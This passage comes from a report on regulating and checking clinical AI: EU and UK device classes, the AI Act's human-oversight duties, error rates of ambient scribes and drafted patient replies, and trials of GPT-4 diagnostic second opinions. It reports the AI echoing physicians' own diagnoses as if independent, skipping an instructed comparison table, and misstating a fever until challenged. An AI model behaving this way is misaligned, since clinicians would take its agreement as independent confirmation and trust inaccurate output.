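| Informs care, for example by listing options | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The clinician's role can lower the software's risk class. Software that helps a doctor diagnose a stroke would be in Class IIb, while software that made the diagnosis on its own would be in Class III. Even software that lists options for a minor complaint is in Class IIa.

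A device's risk class still does not reliably show whether a clinician makes the final decision. RAPS quotes an example from the guidance that places software for diagnosing cancer in Class III. Yet Vara's autonomous triage product, which reports some mammograms with no radiologist, is certified in Class IIb, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. This may be because the product's stated purpose is to identify clearly normal screening images, not to diagnose cancer. A buyer should read the intended use on the certificate rather than infer it from the class.

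### What each class requires

Every manufacturer must evaluate the clinical evidence, keep technical documentation and monitor the device after sale. In Class I, the manufacturer declares that its software complies, and normally nobody outside the company checks this before sale. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body must assess the manufacturer. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states have designated to certify devices.

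The depth of that assessment depends on the device's class. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system for all three higher classes. For Class IIa, it also examines the technical file of at least one representative device in each category. For Class IIb, it examines at least one file in each narrower group of similar devices. It examines every device's file only in Class III. A hospital that buys a Class IIa product may therefore be relying on a certificate based on a review of a different product from the same company. The hospital can ask the manufacturer whether the notified body reviewed this product's file.

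Manufacturers must also report on a device's safety after it goes on sale, at least every two years for Class IIa and every year for Classes IIb and III. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation.

Software that interprets blood, tissue or other samples falls under a separate regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which has Classes A to D. That regulation would cover the program for counting plasma cells in bone marrow smears.

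In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would change Rule 11. The current wording remains in force unless the Parliament and the Council adopt a new one, so anyone planning a purchase several years ahead has reason to monitor the proposal.

### When a medical device is high-risk AI

The EU AI Act adds requirements to those in device law for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Annex I includes the device regulations, and Rule 11 puts most diagnostic software in Class IIa or above, where a notified body must assess it. Most diagnostic AI will therefore be high-risk.

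The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the original Act's high-risk rules for products under Annex I by a year, to 2 August 2028. Article 14, on oversight, and Article 26, on the hospital's duties, start to apply on the same date.

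An earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency healthcare patient triage. Software that ranks emergency department patients by urgency could fall under both annexes, so hospitals would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. It is less clear whether the triage entry covers software that reorders a radiologist's reading list. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification. These may help to settle such cases.

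Manufacturers had hoped for more than a delay. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the trade association MedTech Europe, says that the association had campaigned for a single route through the device regulations, and that industrial AI was exempted but medical devices were not. The final text confirms this. It moves machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly, but leaves the device regulations in Section A. The Commission may later limit particular AI Act requirements for products whose own law gives equal protection. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on meeting both sets of rules without duplicating work.

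The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude features meant only for convenience or efficiency. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* suggests this could help AI features that support clinical workflows. The narrower definition does little for makers of stand-alone diagnostic software, because Article 6(1) also covers AI that is itself the product.

A grace period may matter more to buyers than the dates when the rules start to apply. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a hospital could buy a chest X-ray tool in 2030 that first went on sale in 2027 and has never been assessed under the AI Act. The Act as adopted in 2024 also set a compliance deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended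 for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. Purchasers should therefore ask when the model first went on sale and whether the manufacturer will comply voluntarily.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires the provider (usually the manufacturer) to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

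- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

These duties concern the product's design and the information that comes with it. A manufacturer could meet the second duty by displaying known error rates beside the output, but the article does not require proof that clinicians resist wrong advice.

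Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital or clinic, to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a radiographer assigned to oversee a scan triage tool may be competent, but if only the IT department can switch the tool off and that department closes at six, she lacks the necessary authority after that time.

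The hospital must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must report any serious incident to the provider immediately. The hospital must also inform staff and their representatives before introducing the system in their workplace.

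Providers and deployers already have one weaker duty, which is to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff. Before the Omnibus, the Act required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The high standard for training in Article 26 does not apply yet, so for now a hospital has to decide for itself how much training is enough.

### Does a person have to review each case?

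A breast screening service that wants AI to close normal cases needs to know whether Article 14 allows it. The text supports two readings.

The argument for case-by-case review starts from the requirement that an overseer be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", which nobody can do for a mammogram that no one has looked at. The duties on interpretation and automation bias also seem to assume that a person is looking at an output. On this reading, a service that sends out normal results without anyone checking them has no oversight of the cases in which a cancer could be missed.

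On the other reading, people supervise the system as a whole. Article 14 refers to overseeing the system while it is in use, and calls for measures that match its risks, level of autonomy and context. The abilities it lists for overseers are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". A special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, requires at least two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. If the general duty already required a person to confirm every result, this rule would only have needed to add a second person.

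The second reading fits the text better. The article gives people the power to override a result but does not require them to inspect every one, and the legislators wrote in individual checks where they wanted them. Vara also reads it this way, although the company stands to benefit from that reading.

But staff who supervise the whole system must also be able to act on single cases. If a service releases every normal result within seconds, staff who discover a faulty mammography machine at noon can't withdraw the morning's results before the women receive them. Holding results until the next day would let staff withdraw a batch. The more serious the possible error, the harder it would be to argue that oversight without such a delay is proportionate.

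Authorities cannot enforce either reading against medical devices before August 2028. Anyone running a service without clinician review must also consider the General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it allows fewer exceptions for health data. It is debatable whether a normal screening result has such an effect, so a hospital should take legal advice before assuming that it does not.

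### The United Kingdom's device rules

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU directive that preceded the current EU Regulation. Northern Ireland follows the current EU device rules. Neither regime exempts software just because a clinician reviews its output.

The British rules, which were not written for software, can put a device in a lower class than Rule 11 does. A software device is in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and otherwise usually in Class I, where the maker registers it without an outside assessment. Under *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), software allows direct diagnosis if it gives the diagnosis by itself, if it supplies decisive information for one, or if its maker claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic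 work. A probability of disease counts as decisive if clinicians are meant to rely on it when they choose treatment. Software that monitors vital signs is in Class IIb if a change in them could mean immediate danger.

The MHRA says software might not count as a device if it only provides reference information and the professional relies on their own knowledge. This resembles the US review criterion but is narrower. In one of the MHRA's examples, a product drafts a report from a doctor's dictation and the patient's test results, then suggests diagnoses with little or no reasoning. The MHRA calls this product a device and notes that the professional is expected to rely on the output. It does not say that the product would be exempt if it showed its reasoning.

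### Ambient scribes in Britain

The same guidance, published on 29 July 2026, decides how most ambient scribes are classified. They are not medical devices if they only transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft a letter, or suggest clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud, and a clinician reviews the result. This reverses an April 2025 requirement from NHS England, reported by PharmiWeb, that suppliers register summarising scribes as Class I devices.

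A scribe becomes a medical device when its maker intends it to do more than summarise. The MHRA describes one with an optional "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses, and another that orders follow-up tests without asking a clinician. In a third example, an ordinary summarising scribe is a device only because its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a scribe if the sales material implies the opposite. A hospital should therefore keep the brochures and sales slides with the contract.

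Under the exemption, the scribe that left the man's breathlessness out of his draft note would not be a medical device, so its maker would have no duty under device law to report the incident to the MHRA. The health service has to rely on other safeguards for such incidents.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* sets out the requirements for using AI scribes in the NHS. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* dates the third version of that guidance to 29 July 2026, the same day as the MHRA's guidance. Whether or not the scribe is a medical device, the supplier must complete a clinical safety case under the DCB0129 standard. The organisation that uses the scribe must complete its own under DCB0160, with a hazard log and a monitoring plan. It must also appoint a clinical safety officer and assess the effect on data protection.

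NHS England tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. So in the NHS, the clinician is meant to be the final decision-maker for a note even where device law does not apply. The risks listed in the guidance include automation bias, missing information and mistakes of context, such as recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. NHS England also advises organisations to check that the software handles different accents and speech disorders, and to collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

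NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but inclusion is weak evidence of quality. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any supplier. The rules still apply during pilots, which can last up to four months. An NHS organisation may remain liable for harm because it cannot hand its duty of care to a supplier. A contract can help it recover the cost, so NHS England recommends involving lawyers before the purchase.

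A clinician can also unintentionally use a scribe beyond its approved role. If a doctor types "what have I missed?" into a scribe built on a language model, the scribe may return a list of diagnoses. The MHRA says that misuse does not by itself give a product a new intended purpose, but it expects makers to design their products to guard against it. NHS organisations should test such prompts before buying a scribe.

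### Proposals for new UK rules

On 10 September 2026, an independent commission that the MHRA had set up a year earlier published its recommendations on AI in healthcare. It proposes staged authorisation, in which a new model starts under close supervision and gains wider approval as evidence from real use accumulates. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, a public source of safety information about each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

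According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that manufacturers themselves classify many AI devices as Class I, which leaves little known about the devices' risks and benefits. It also found that some of these devices may need more than registration before use. It recommends a clearer definition of a medical device, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and contracts that divide responsibility so that front-line staff do not carry all of it.

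These are recommendations, and the current rules stay in place until the government or Parliament changes them. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) says that a separate response will come from across government. For now, a British hospital that buys Class I software should itself carry out the scrutiny that the commission wants a regulator to do.

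### The same use in three jurisdictions

The table applies the rules to one typical product for each use. Vara's Class IIb classification comes from its certificate. The other EU and UK classes are only the likely result of the rules, so a buyer should check them against the product's documents. The UK column covers Great Britain. In the EU, every product in Class IIa or above will also be high-risk AI once the high-risk rules apply, subject to the grace period.

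| Use and product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note drafting: a scribe that summarises a consultation for the clinician to edit | Probably not a device | Probably not a device if its only purpose is documentation | Not a device |
| Data extraction: a tool that collects existing results and letters into a summary | Generally not a device | Not a device if it only retrieves; may be one if it interprets | Not a device if it adds no new clinical information |
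| Diagnostic suggestions: a list of possible diseases from symptoms and blood results | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, Class I or IIa |
| Alerts: a sepsis alarm on a ward | Device | Device, probably Class IIb | Device, Class IIa or IIb |
| Scan triage: software that moves suspected brain bleeds up the list | Class II device (CADt) | Device, probably Class IIb | Device, probably Class IIa |
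| Reading alongside a clinician: software that marks and rates breast lesions | Class II device (CADe and CADx) | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, probably Class IIa |
| Second reader: AI that reads mammograms independently | Device; the clearance must cover independent reading | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, probably Class IIa |
| Reporting with no clinician: a retinal test for diabetic eye disease | Class II device, on prescription | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, probably Class IIa |
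| Reporting with no clinician: Vara's autonomous triage | Outside the four radiology types; would need its own authorisation | Device, certified in Class IIb | Device, probably Class IIa |

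## Writing notes and extracting data from records

Most ambient scribes reach clinics without regulatory review, because software that only drafts notes usually falls outside device law. The main safeguard is the clinician who reads and signs the draft. Randomised trials suggest that scribes can save some time and may ease exhaustion, but there is much less evidence that clinicians catch errors in the drafts.

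### From speech or old records to a draft

A phone or computer records the consultation, and speech recognition software transcribes it. A large language model then writes a note under headings such as history, examination and plan. According to *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, drafting a note for a 15-minute consultation took about a minute in one comparison. Clinicians in simulations then needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. Once the clinician signs the note, colleagues treat it as an account of what happened.

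Dictation software writes down only what a doctor chooses to say. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* explains that an ambient scribe also interprets a conversation, so it can leave out details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or make something up.

Extraction software works from documents instead of speech. It typically searches the record for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which fills in a form or writes a summary. If the search misses a document, such as an old report of a lung nodule, the model never receives it.

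### Where errors enter

| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient answered a question about allergies, but the note gives no allergy status beside a new prescription | The recording, or the clinician's memory |
| Invention | The note of a telephone consultation describes a physical examination | The type of appointment |
| Wrong attribution | The note gives the patient's mother a cancer that her grandmother had | The recording, or the patient |
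| Wrong negation | The patient has swollen, red knees, but the note says she denies swelling and redness | The recording, or the examination |
| Plan recorded as done | The patient still has to book a heart tracing, but the note says the clinic did one that day | The test result, which does not exist |
| Outdated fact copied forward | A summary lists a blood thinner that the patient stopped taking last year | The current medication list |

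Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the first five examples in an audit of three commercial scribes, reported in *One note in three*. The sixth is hypothetical, but copying is common in hospital records even without AI. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found 54 to 78% duplication across successive notes. A summary tool may find the same outdated drug in five notes when the entry was copied from the first into the other four, and the repetition makes it look well supported.

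A scribe's errors are harder to notice when they are plausible. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an easily spotted error, in which a scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one scribe made a more plausible error when it replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

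AI scribes can also copy an interpreter's errors into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test of two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter errors. One scribe copied 11 of them into the note and the other copied 12. Of the ten errors that affected the patient's own words, the scribes copied eight and ten, respectively. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language cannot find these errors by comparing the note with what she heard.

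### Time saved and burnout in the randomised trials

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use another AI scribe, Nabla, or continue with usual care for two months. Compared with usual care, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could easily be due to chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so these averages may understate the time saved when they used them.

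Scores for work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. DAX seems to have eased exhaustion without saving measurable time. That benefit may be real, since a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient, but the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers.

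*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin trial of the scribe Abridge with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The investigators randomly assigned participants to start in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as a comparison. After the investigators removed extreme values, the scribe saved about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) of note writing per eight-hour day. After a similar correction, the reduction in work outside normal hours was not statistically significant. The share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The health system and a federal grant paid for the trial, with no funding from the vendor.

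In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) gave 160 clinicians each of two scribes in random order. One scribe saved about three minutes a day more than the other. Burnout scores fell with both, but every participant used a scribe, so the trial cannot show how much of the fall the scribes caused. Neither scribe had much effect on work outside scheduled hours.

Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a similar saving from a larger observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five US hospitals. The 1,809 who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, but they were not chosen at random. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the certainty of the evidence on time as low and notes that two products dominate the research.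 A buyer could reasonably expect anything from no saving to about 20 minutes a day.

The trials give little information about errors. Doctors in the trial by Lukac and colleagues reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and there was one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, the investigators used a language model to grade 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The notes could include a small number of dangerous ones and still average this high.

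### How many notes contain an error

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. The doctors reported an accidental omission in 18% of the rated notes. Because they were rating notes of their own consultations, they could have missed omissions of details they had also forgotten.

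Fox and colleagues compared notes with transcripts instead. They ran 142 consultations, most played by actors or taken from research collections, through three scribes and obtained 565 notes. The language model Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every possible error of some importance, and another model settled disagreements. At least one confirmed error appeared in 31.3% of the notes. The share fell to 24.8% after excluding invented identities and dates, which access to a patient record might have prevented.

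Two doctors checked samples of these possible errors without knowing which ones the models had confirmed. One doctor, an author of the study, agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and the other agreed with all 12. But both also judged every rejected candidate in their samples to be a real error, so the models may have been too strict in confirming errors. When the researchers told Claude Opus 5 to apply the standard of an informal read before signing, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5% in the same sample. A vendor's error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the buyer knows what the reviewers counted as an error.

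Whether errors are counted per sentence or per note matters as much. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences written by a language model and found invented content in 1.47% of them. If errors fell independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share would probably be lower.

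Doctors make mistakes in their notes too. In another vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. A hospital that wants to know whether a scribe makes its records worse should audit some notes written before it bought the scribe.

### Summaries and extracted data

Error rates for consultation notes do not apply to summaries of old records, because the software has to choose from far more material when summarizing. Some studies of summaries and extracted data test whether each statement is true, while others test whether anything important is missing.

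Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chung and colleagues on AI-written summaries of hospital stays. The best AI checker, with access to the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in the summaries. Such a checker could help a clinician find unsupported statements, but it starts from what the summary contains, so it can't ensure that nothing is missing.

Omissions can be the most common error in AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 86.3% of the errors in a 2024 study by Kernberg and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts. In Fox and colleagues' own audit, omissions made up 23.1% of errors, but their models confirmed only 6% of suspected omissions, compared with 32% of suspected wrong doses. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but to confirm an omission, they must also judge whether the missing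 fact belonged in the note.

Structured data are easier to check. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, researchers tested a scribe that used video and sound to record simulated medication histories. Compared with a human record, it got 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) wrong. Ten were omissions and 36 were wrong entries, one of which recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. A hospital should look at error rates for each field separately, since a wrong allergy can do more harm than a wrong date of birth.

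### Drafted replies to patients

Some electronic record systems use a language model to draft answers to the messages that patients send through an online portal. A clinician edits the draft and sends it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a simulation that tested this review directly. The researchers gave 20 primary care doctors 18 drafted replies, four of which contained a significant error:

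- a misspelt drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Twenty doctors each reviewed four AI-drafted replies that contained an error. Each error was missed by at least 65% of the doctors, and between 35% and 45% sent each draft without changing a word. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

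The study had twenty doctors answer fictitious patients, so it cannot establish how often this happens in practice. The result is still a serious warning, because the doctors' task was to review the drafts. The missed ketoacidosis is especially worrying because the draft gave plausible general advice about stomach viruses, and a doctor could find the problem only by working out from the parent's message what might be wrong with the child.

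In everyday use, clinicians discard many AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of their drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to read. Across 35 studies of drafted replies, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that time savings were inconsistent and that nearly every draft in live pilots needed editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a drafted reply than writing one.

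Clinicians may discard drafts because of their tone or length and still overlook a clinical error in the ones they keep, so a low rate of draft use does not show that their review catches clinical errors.

### When a clerical tool becomes diagnostic

A scribe records a diagnosis when it writes down what the doctor told the patient, such as that he probably has gastroenteritis, but it proposes one when it writes a diagnosis that nobody in the room said. It can propose a diagnosis this way even if it has no feature for suggesting them. The Dutch-speaking cardiologists found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about cancer treatment. If they had signed the draft, the next reader would have taken the line for a specialist's instruction.

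Omissions can affect a diagnosis just as much, as with the man whose breathlessness was missing from his draft note. In 22 of the consultations that Fox and colleagues studied, one scribe product left out a working diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud.

The risk increases when another program uses the note. For example, if the note omits a patient's breathlessness, software that suggests diagnoses from the record may rank heart failure low or leave it out, and the doctor who reviews the list has no sign that the input was incomplete. Similarly, a note that records a planned heart tracing as done could stop a reminder to arrange it. In both cases the clinician still makes the final decision, but bases it on an earlier error.

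### How many errors remain after signing

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes a week, 3% of the drafts contain a clinically important error, and clinicians catch 70% of those errors when they sign. Of the 30 faulty drafts, they correct 21 and sign 9:

Uncorrected notes = notes × error rate × (1 − share caught) = 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.30 = 9

That is 468 faulty notes a year. The 3% error rate and 70% catch rate are only illustrative, and changing either one changes the result a great deal. If clinicians caught 35% of the errors, about 20 faulty notes would remain each week. That 35% is the highest catch rate the message simulation allows for any single planted error. If 31.3% of drafts had an important error and clinicians caught 70% of them, about 94 faulty notes would remain each week.

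*For the record* reports a more hopeful figure for older speech recognition software, where human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of nearly 90%. But that software's errors were mainly misrecognized words. A language model's omissions leave nothing odd on the page for a reader to notice, so a clinic should measure how many errors its own reviewers catch before relying on a rate that high.

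### Who should check what

The right check depends on what someone will do with the text. The table sets out a workable minimum.

| Output | Who checks | Against which source | Before what | Is a sample enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation note | The clinician who saw the patient | Memory, plus the recording or transcript for doses, allergies and denied symptoms | Signing, ideally before the next patient | No |
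| Reply to a patient | The clinician responsible for the reply | The patient's message and record, read before the draft | Sending | No |
| Fact from an old record | The clinician who will act on it | The original document | The decision that depends on it | No |
| "Nothing found" in an old record | The same clinician | The part of the record where the item would be | Ruling the item out | No, if it could change treatment |
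| Handover summary | A clinician who knows the patient | Current medication list, recent results and latest letters | Handover | No |
| Data that another tool uses for a patient | The clinician who uses that tool's output | The original values and notes | Acting on the output | No, for data that could change the output |
| Totals for audits or research | A trained record reviewer | Full records, including some where the software found nothing | Using the totals | Yes, if the sample is random |

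Checking a sample of records is enough only when an error in one record cannot change that patient's care. Every other output needs its own check, and sampling can only measure how well those checks work. For AI scribes, a reviewer who was not in the room measures this by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings. The clinic therefore has to keep recordings or transcripts long enough for this review, and should agree on how long with the supplier and its own data protection officer before buying.

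Reviewers also need a written definition of an important error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether flagged errors were real. Having two reviewers check each note, with a rule for settling disagreements, would make the results more reliable.

Small samples can be falsely reassuring. In the example above, 9 of every 1,000 signed notes have an important error, so a reviewer who checked 50 notes a week would find none in about 64% of weeks. Even 300 notes in a row without an error would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 10 faulty notes a week. Clinics are more likely to find errors if they review more notes from telephone consultations, visits with an interpreter and visits that ended in a new prescription. They should report those results separately from the random sample. They also need to repeat the reviews because, as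 Afshar and Baumann warn, a vendor can change a scribe without telling its users.

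## Suggesting diagnoses from text and test results

A suggested diagnosis is harder for a clinician to check than a draft note, which she can compare with the consultation it describes. Nobody yet knows the right diagnosis, so she has to judge the suggestion from the same findings she would use to make the diagnosis herself. In trials, language models have improved physicians' answers on written test cases and the quality of the diagnoses clinicians recorded in real clinics, but a large randomised trial in real care found no clear difference in how patients fared.

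### Five arrangements

The timing of the AI's opinion determines how much of the diagnosis is still open when the clinician sees it.

| Arrangement | What the clinician sees, and when | What remains to decide | Model in the studies below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation at will | An answer, whenever she asks for one | Whether to ask, and whether to act on the answer | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| AI first | The AI's diagnoses and next steps, before she has recorded her own | Which suggestions to accept, and what the list lacks | GPT-4 with custom instructions |
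| Clinician first | The AI's diagnoses and a comparison with hers, after she has recorded them | Whether to revise her answer | GPT-4 with custom instructions |
| Background check | A warning, if the AI finds a problem in what she has just recorded | Whether to change a decision she has already made | GPT-4o |
| AI interview | A proposed diagnosis and plan, after the AI has questioned the patient | Whether to approve, edit or reject the proposal, or see the patient first | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

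For example, a doctor may suspect depression in a patient with fatigue, weight loss and low sodium, and not think of adrenal insufficiency. If she has to request the AI's opinion, she may be too sure of her own to ask. If the AI goes first, she reads "adrenal insufficiency" before she has settled on a diagnosis, but she may not look for diseases missing from the AI's list. If she writes down her diagnosis first, she then sees that the AI's suggestion differs. An AI that checks her decisions in the background might interrupt her as she prescribes an antidepressant. If the AI interviews the patient, she would read its proposed diagnosis without having met the patient.

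The clinician makes the final decision in all five arrangements, but the background check carries the same risk of omission errors as an alert on a ward.

Published studies matter all the more to buyers because some of this software falls outside US device law.

### The first trials with GPT-4

In 2024 Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Access to the model made no significant difference to their diagnostic reasoning. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports median scores of 74% for physicians with conventional resources and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians in their trial lacked skill in prompting the model. About a third of those physicians had never used generative AI.

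Goh and colleagues' second trial, in 2025, tested patient-management decisions rather than diagnoses. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues' summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone.

### Which opinion comes first

Everett and colleagues reused the cases and scoring system from the 2024 trial but changed how physicians and the model worked together. Without further training GPT-4, they instructed it to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's, criticise both and invite discussion.

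Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each worked through up to six cases in an hour. The cases came from real patients and included the history, examination and test results. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it.

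The investigators randomly assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one of two workflows. The 27 physicians in the first-opinion group pasted each case into the AI system and could read its analysis before writing their own. The 43 in the second-opinion group answered first, using sources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. They then pasted in the case and their answers. After reading the AI's analysis and a table of agreements and disagreements, they kept or revised their answers.

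Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The difference between the two AI workflows could be due to chance, since the results were compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for the second-opinion workflow to an 8-point advantage for the first-opinion one. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. The first-opinion group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient, and this difference was statistically significant.

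The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, and the 75% figure is the average of the second-opinion group's first answers. Some of that group's 7-point gain may therefore come from looking at the case twice rather than from the AI. The first-opinion result doesn't have this problem because it compares different physicians.

The AI also made some answers worse. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Nearly all participants still said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

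That confidence is a concern because the AI's second opinion was not independent. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases for anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an opinion read before forming one's own. The AI's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen them and in 48% when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. This happened even though the model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer. If a physician writes "pneumonia" and the AI then lists pneumonia, she may think that two separate readings of the case agree when the AI has partly repeated her own.

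A physician's opinion can also improve the AI's answer. The trade article *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which pooled input from clinicians helped models rank diagnoses. A hospital therefore has to choose between an AI that builds on the clinician's opinion and one that checks it. To check it, the software could analyse the record before the clinician enters an opinion and withhold the result until she has committed to one. Everett and colleagues did not test this version, but it would prevent the AI from anchoring on the clinician's opinion while still protecting her from anchoring on the AI's.

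The two workflows took similar amounts of time, about 10.5 minutes per case when the AI went first and 11.5 when it went second. Despite its instructions, the AI left out the table comparing the two opinions in 10% of second-opinion cases. It also gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same case. It told one participant that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) had a fever, and corrected itself only when the physician objected.

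Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory. The participants were paid volunteers, and more than 90% had used generative AI before, so they may have been more receptive to it than most physicians.

### AI Consult at the clinician's request

Evidence from real patient care comes mainly from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the care there is provided by clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship. Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic patient record. In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to have GPT-4o comment on their notes.

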